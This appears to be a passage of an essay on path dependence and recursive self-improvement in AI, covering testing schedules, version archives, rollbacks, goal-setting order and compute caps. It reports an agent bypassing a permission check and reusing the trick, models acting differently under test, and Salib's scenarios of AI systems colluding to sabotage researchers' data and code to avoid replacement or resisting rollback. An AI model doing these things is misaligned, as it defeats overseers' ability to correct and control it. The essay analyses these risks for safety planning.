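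Robert Kirk replied to Hebbar and Hubinger that path dependence is a property of a particular training process, not of AI as a whole, so developers can choose how much of it they want. Hubinger agreed. Experiments with small networks support this. For example, raising the learning rate again can remove the effects of a bad start. Retraining from scratch removes any effect stored only in the old weights.

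Another commenter would have bet on "basically no path dependence" in most current architectures, because training results replicate so well. Someone else replied with the example of a small network trained with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps, then without it. The network learned a different boundary between two classes than it did without the early penalty, and kept that boundary for at least 5,000 steps. The two agreed that nearly all random starts might lead to one result while a deliberate nudge leads to another, but disagreed about whether to call this path dependence. Agreement between random seeds shows that chance differences matter little, but steering relies on deliberate interventions, which could still change the result.

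Another reply is that the main source of path dependence relevant to safety will be a model's influence on its own training data or feedback. In ordinary pretraining, the text doesn't depend on what the model does, but in reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of trying an approach on each attempt, it will almost certainly try that approach at least once in 1,000 attempts, and training can reinforce the approach if it works. If earlier training has cut that chance to 0.01%, there is about a 90% probability that the approach never appears in those 1,000 attempts, in which case RL can't reinforce it.

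### When to test

Testing early is worthwhile if the measured property lasts, but developers can't assume it will. Lu and colleagues' models had similar refusal rates after fine-tuning and diverged only under later training. It would therefore make sense to give a disposable copy a sample of the next planned training and retest it before training the real system.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss slow damage. Suppose a system refuses 90% of harmful requests and each update lowers that rate by half a percentage point. With 1,000 test requests per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is too large to reliably detect a half-point drop. After 20 updates the rate has fallen by 10 points, which a comparison with the original version would easily detect.

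*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) recommends evaluating individual versions, updates, sequences of updates and whole lineages. For example, a coding agent gets around a permission check, receives a high score and saves the workaround as a reusable skill. The agent then uses the skill in later tasks without the original context, and a model trained on the resulting work may learn the same shortcut, which a test of one version might never trigger.

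Some updates call for a full retest even if they look small. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that when an update changes the mechanism that selects successors, developers must recheck earlier guarantees. In robotics, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that a new controller can operate outside the assumptions behind an old safety guard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* expects self-improvement to arrive through many compounding changes to models, tools and the software that coordinates them. Developers would then have no obvious date for a single decisive test.

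This kind of testing fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, if a late change destroys the property that earlier tests measured, or if the evaluator has inherited the system's blind spots. Gong and colleagues warn that revising an evaluator with outputs it previously selected can reinforce its errors, which is a good reason to keep at least one evaluator outside the self-improvement loop.

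### Which versions to keep, and when to branch

Archives of coding agents suggest that a version's score only partly predicts how well its descendants will perform, but there is only limited evidence that a search needs its weaker versions. A stronger reason to keep them is to find where a fault began. If a team has saved 1,000 versions and the fault persists once it appears, testing the middle version and repeatedly halving the range will locate its origin in about ten tests. This method fails if the fault comes and goes, or if early versions were too weak to show it. For example, an agent that can't yet bypass a permission check will pass a test for bypassing it, whatever its tendencies.

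Each saved version should include the weights, optimizer state, code, tools, memory and evaluator, along with a record of the data that version produced. Storing these versions where the system cannot edit them also matters, because an agent with edit access could damage the copies needed to recover from its mistakes.

Branching means developing several copies of one saved version separately. It is most useful before a step that would be hard to reverse, such as letting the system change its own training method. If the branches end up behaving very differently, developers learn that one run doesn't reliably predict how others will turn out, and they can continue from a better branch. If the branches all end up alike, further branches add little. But the branches share the saved version's faults, so similar results don't show that the saved version was sound.

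Choosing the best branch also introduces a bias. If ten branches are equally safe and their test errors are independent, the highest scorer will on average look about 1.5 standard errors safer than it is. Developers can correct for this by testing the chosen branch again on new tasks.

Replays can help a team decide how far to roll back. If a fault has a 30% chance of recurring from a saved version, five replays have an 83% chance of producing it at least once. If the fault recurs often, the saved version or the training procedure already contains the cause, so the team should go back further or change the procedure. If it never recurs in many replays, it was probably an accident, and the team can reasonably continue from that version.

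### What rolling back the weights leaves behind

Suppose version 5 of a system has a fault. Before anyone notices, it writes training data for version 6, edits a shared testing tool and adds instructions to a memory store. Restoring the weights of version 4 undoes none of this. The restored model still reads the new instructions and uses the edited tool, and version 6 keeps running with whatever it learned. If the team then trains a replacement on the data version 5 wrote, the fault may return.

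OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of this, in which the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, where answers with creature words earned higher rewards in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

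The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which some rewarded answers showed the habit, the model then produced more answers like them, and some of those became fine-tuning data. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins. The model showed the habit even though it never launched with the personality, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit.

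Restoring an earlier model would not have removed the goblins from GPT-5.5, but OpenAI could at least search for words like "goblin". Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that some traits can pass invisibly through data, where a word filter would miss them. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend recording where data, skills and models came from, so that developers can trace what descends from a faulty version. With such a record, a team can quarantine the data and rebuild the affected successors; otherwise, it may have to discard everything produced after the fault began.

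A system that modifies itself may also change its own recovery procedure. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that a robot's revised reset routine may no longer return it to a safe starting state. Developers should therefore keep the tools for restoring a system separate from the tools the system can edit. Even then, a rollback cannot undo messages the system has already sent or retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

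### Whether to fix goals before raising capability

The case for fixing goals first is that people may be able to inspect a weak model's goals but not a strong one's. If those goals persist, an early check protects later versions too. Experiments by Tice and colleagues provide some evidence of persistence, since the benefit of pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI partly survived post-training.

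A model's goals can also change after they have been checked. OpenAI found that fine-tuning a model to give incorrect information in one narrow area could make it misaligned in unrelated areas, while fine-tuning it to give correct information did not. A capability update could therefore change a model's goals even if the two seem unrelated.

Experiments that move safety data between training stages suggest that repeating safety training works better than doing it once at the start. Lu and colleagues tested order directly and found that safety text protected refusal behavior better when it came last. A sensible sequence would be to train and test for acceptable goals, raise capability by a limited amount, then train and test again before raising it further. This could still fail if late safety training changes only surface behavior and leaves the underlying goals unchanged.

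A weak system's goals can also look right only because it has few options. Hebbar and Hubinger give the example of AI systems trained to automate a factory that later become capable of hacking the internet for more computing power. Their earlier training would not have shown how their goals apply to that choice. Early checks are therefore more convincing for behavior a weak system can already show than for decisions it has never been able to make.

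### Would an AI system refuse to improve itself?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI system might have good reason not to build a better version of itself. A more capable successor could have different goals and be better at pursuing them, so it would threaten the original much as misaligned AI threatens people. (Salib uses words like "want" as metaphors. The argument requires only that the system acts as if it had goals.)

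A system couldn't preserve its goals in a successor just by giving it the same reward, because training can produce goals that differ from the reward. In one experiment, an AI system earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so the system learned to collect them all. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. Copying the reward for opening chests wouldn't be enough to pass on that goal of collecting keys.

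Salib's prediction depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals.

| Order of emergence | Predicted behavior | Initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognize, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align successors | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognize | Improves without pausing | High |
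| Recognize, improve, align | Waits until it can do both safely | Low |
| Recognize, align, improve | Waits until it can do both safely | Low |
| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers "recognize, improve, align" by far the most likely order. To improve itself deliberately, a system must understand that it has goals and that a better system could pursue them in unexpected ways, which is nearly enough to recognize the risk. Aligning a successor is harder than building one, because most ways of building a capable system would not give it the right goals. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau at roughly human-level capability, at least if AI systems can influence the outcome.

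Salib argues that the dangerous-looking orders, in which alignment comes early, would be likely only if alignment were easy. People can already improve AI, so if aligning it were easier than improving it, they would probably soon be able to do that too.

The weakest step is from recognizing a risk to refusing to take it, because a model can explain why successors might be dangerous and still help to build them when asked. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch and then improve it, and the system did both with very little guidance. This is a weak test because the small model posed no threat to the system that trained it. Coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds are a closer case, though their language models stay fixed.

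Salib excludes narrow systems that people use as tools to improve AI, but people direct much of today's automated research. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company has largely automated the training of experimental models, with people directing the experiments. The plateau has not appeared either. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, though Anthropic commissioned the report, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. This evidence shows that improvement does not depend on what an autonomous system would choose, though it doesn't refute Salib's claim about that choice. Salib first wrote the paper in May 2023, when AI systems were much worse at research.

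Self-improvement also comes in degrees. Commenters on a forum version of the paper suggested faster chips, added tools, temporary copies that are soon deleted, and small steps with backups. Salib accepts that some changes are less risky but expects smaller gains from them. Salib also argues that a successor with new goals would not want to return to a backup. That is a serious problem if the successor controls the backups, but developers who control them don't need its consent to restore one.

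Refusing to improve itself may also fail to protect the original system. Suppose the system values its current situation at 1. If it improves itself, there is a 40% chance that its successor shares its goals and achieves twice as much, and a 60% chance that its successor achieves nothing the original values. The expected value is 0.8, so it should refuse. But if there is a 50% chance that people will replace it anyway with a system that achieves nothing it values, refusing is worth only 0.5, and improving itself becomes the better choice. Competition between laboratories could make replacement more likely and so reverse Salib's conclusion, even if the system recognizes the risk and can't solve alignment.

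Salib suggests that AI systems might cooperate to stop people from building replacements, for instance by sharing their code so that each can trust the others' plans. They could then corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to the researchers' software. This might slow progress, but safety teams are trying to prevent this kind of sabotage. Developers who want alignment to come before further capability gains should build that rule into their own procedures instead of relying on AI systems to impose it.

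### Do early choices wash out?

Some early choices could matter far beyond a few generations of models, but a common objection is that their effects will fade. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines a version of this objection, that effects on the very distant future may be nearly impossible to predict. If an early effect loses 1% of its strength each year, half of it remains after 69 years, but less than 0.005% remains after 1,000. On this view, steering early AI systems could still prevent a disaster, but it would rarely improve the distant future in a predictable way.

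William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could stop the effects of earlier choices from fading. People have had limited control over the future because they die, can't choose their successors' values and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work people can, might remove these limits.

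MacAskill's most detailed example is a constitution enforced by AGI. Its founders would train an AGI to understand and uphold the constitution, give it the power to do so, and store copies of its weights in several places. As later enforcement systems learned and changed, the founders' institution could reload the original AGI to check whether those systems still followed the same goals, rather than to replace them as in an ordinary rollback.

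Other mechanisms would work through people and their descendants. Leaders might live indefinitely, alter their own minds so that certain beliefs never change, or design new beings to share their values. Several common causes of change could also disappear. A single world power would face no outside competition, a civilization that had discovered every major technology would face no disruptive inventions, and groups that settled different star systems might be able to defend them forever.

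A group wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, and its chance of lasting forever is zero. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

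MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, in how good the future will be. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three. Both figures are judgments, and the mechanisms depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. The constitution, for example, requires someone to align an AGI reliably and keep its interpretation of old rules sensible in a world the founders never imagined.

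Technology can also increase variety. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* argues, against MacAskill's earlier book, that writing preserved old ideas but also led to a great many new ones. A reader of the Forethought summary objects that several immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting values might compete, so natural selection could continue. MacAskill's case is stronger if one group dominates or if defense is much easier than attack.

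In experiments on today's models, further training often weakens earlier behavior, so the evidence mostly favors the view that early influences wash out. But nobody in those experiments was trying to preserve the behavior. MacAskill's argument is about people or systems that would keep checking for change and correcting it, and those experiments didn't test how well that would work.

### Limits on computation and on algorithm research

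Governments could also slow self-improvement by limiting inputs such as compute. How well a compute limit works depends on whether new algorithms require more compute. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. The proposal also recommends restricting research on algorithms because, it says, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. It recommends this despite calling such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea".

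At that rate, after five years a capped run would match a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations on today's algorithms. If efficiency at fixed compute instead doubles every 13 months, as in the estimate derived from Gundlach and colleagues, the figure is about 2.5 × 10²⁵, roughly a tenth as much. A cap would then stay effective for longer than the proposal assumes, and restricting research would be less necessary.

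The same reasoning counts against plans that restrict algorithms while compute keeps growing. *AI 2040*, a plan that Forethought discusses, would raise training runs from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought puts the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 6× at 10¹⁵ operations and 28× at 10¹⁷. If a new algorithm's advantage grew at that rate over the planned millionfold increase in compute, it would become about 100 times as large, or about 50 times by the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted. Even a poor implementation would then stand out, so it would be hard to keep the algorithm hidden by restricting research.

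A cap on training runs would miss some improvements, since developers can improve scaffolds without training a model and much post-training could stay below the cap. A long-lasting cap might also lead to a burst of progress once it is lifted. If many algorithms become useful only above 10²⁴ operations, lifting the cap all at once could let researchers discover them all within a short time, so raising it in stages, with tests in between, would be safer.

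Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, calls for immediate limits on the use of self-improvement. Such a rule could cover scaffolds and post-training, which a compute cap misses, but regulators would have to define self-improvement and detect it inside companies, which is harder than counting large training runs. The two kinds of limit cover different routes to progress, so a government worried about both routes would need some version of each limit.

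### The risk of fixing the wrong thing

Suppose developers have a 70% chance of choosing good goals for a system if they fix them now, and a 90% chance if they wait until they understand more. Suppose also that the system may become too hard to change while they wait, and that its goals would then turn out badly. Waiting is still better if the risk of this is below about 22%, because 0.78 × 0.90 is about 0.70. Developers who expect early choices to last have a reason to act soon, but it is also more important that they choose well.

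*On the prospects of longtermism* argues that accidental effects may be more likely to do harm than good, because harming others is generally easier than benefiting them. MacAskill raises a related worry about deliberate choices. Designing AI systems to share today's values could preserve today's moral errors, because moral progress may depend on new generations that don't simply inherit their predecessors' views.

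The people who would have to choose how to steer self-improvement disagree about what to prepare for. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they imagined different futures, from a stronger version of current AI to systems whose reasoning people could never follow.

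Conitzer argues that if people fully automate alignment research, building the system that does it is the last alignment work they do. If that system has the wrong goals, it may pass them on to everything it builds. Keeping people involved would help only if they can understand the systems' decisions and have time to reject them, which becomes harder as the systems get faster and more capable.

Developers could reduce the risk by settling early how people can correct a system and leaving more of its goals open to change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* considers whether a system's goals change only with human authorization. Under such a rule, developers would try to permanently preserve authorized people's ability to inspect, stop and restore the system, while letting them revise its goals. That ability would need to be highly path dependent and many other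 properties much less so, and no experiment has shown that developers can achieve both in the same system. This approach also makes it hard to reverse the choice of who can authorize changes, and a small group with that power could use it to exclude everyone else.
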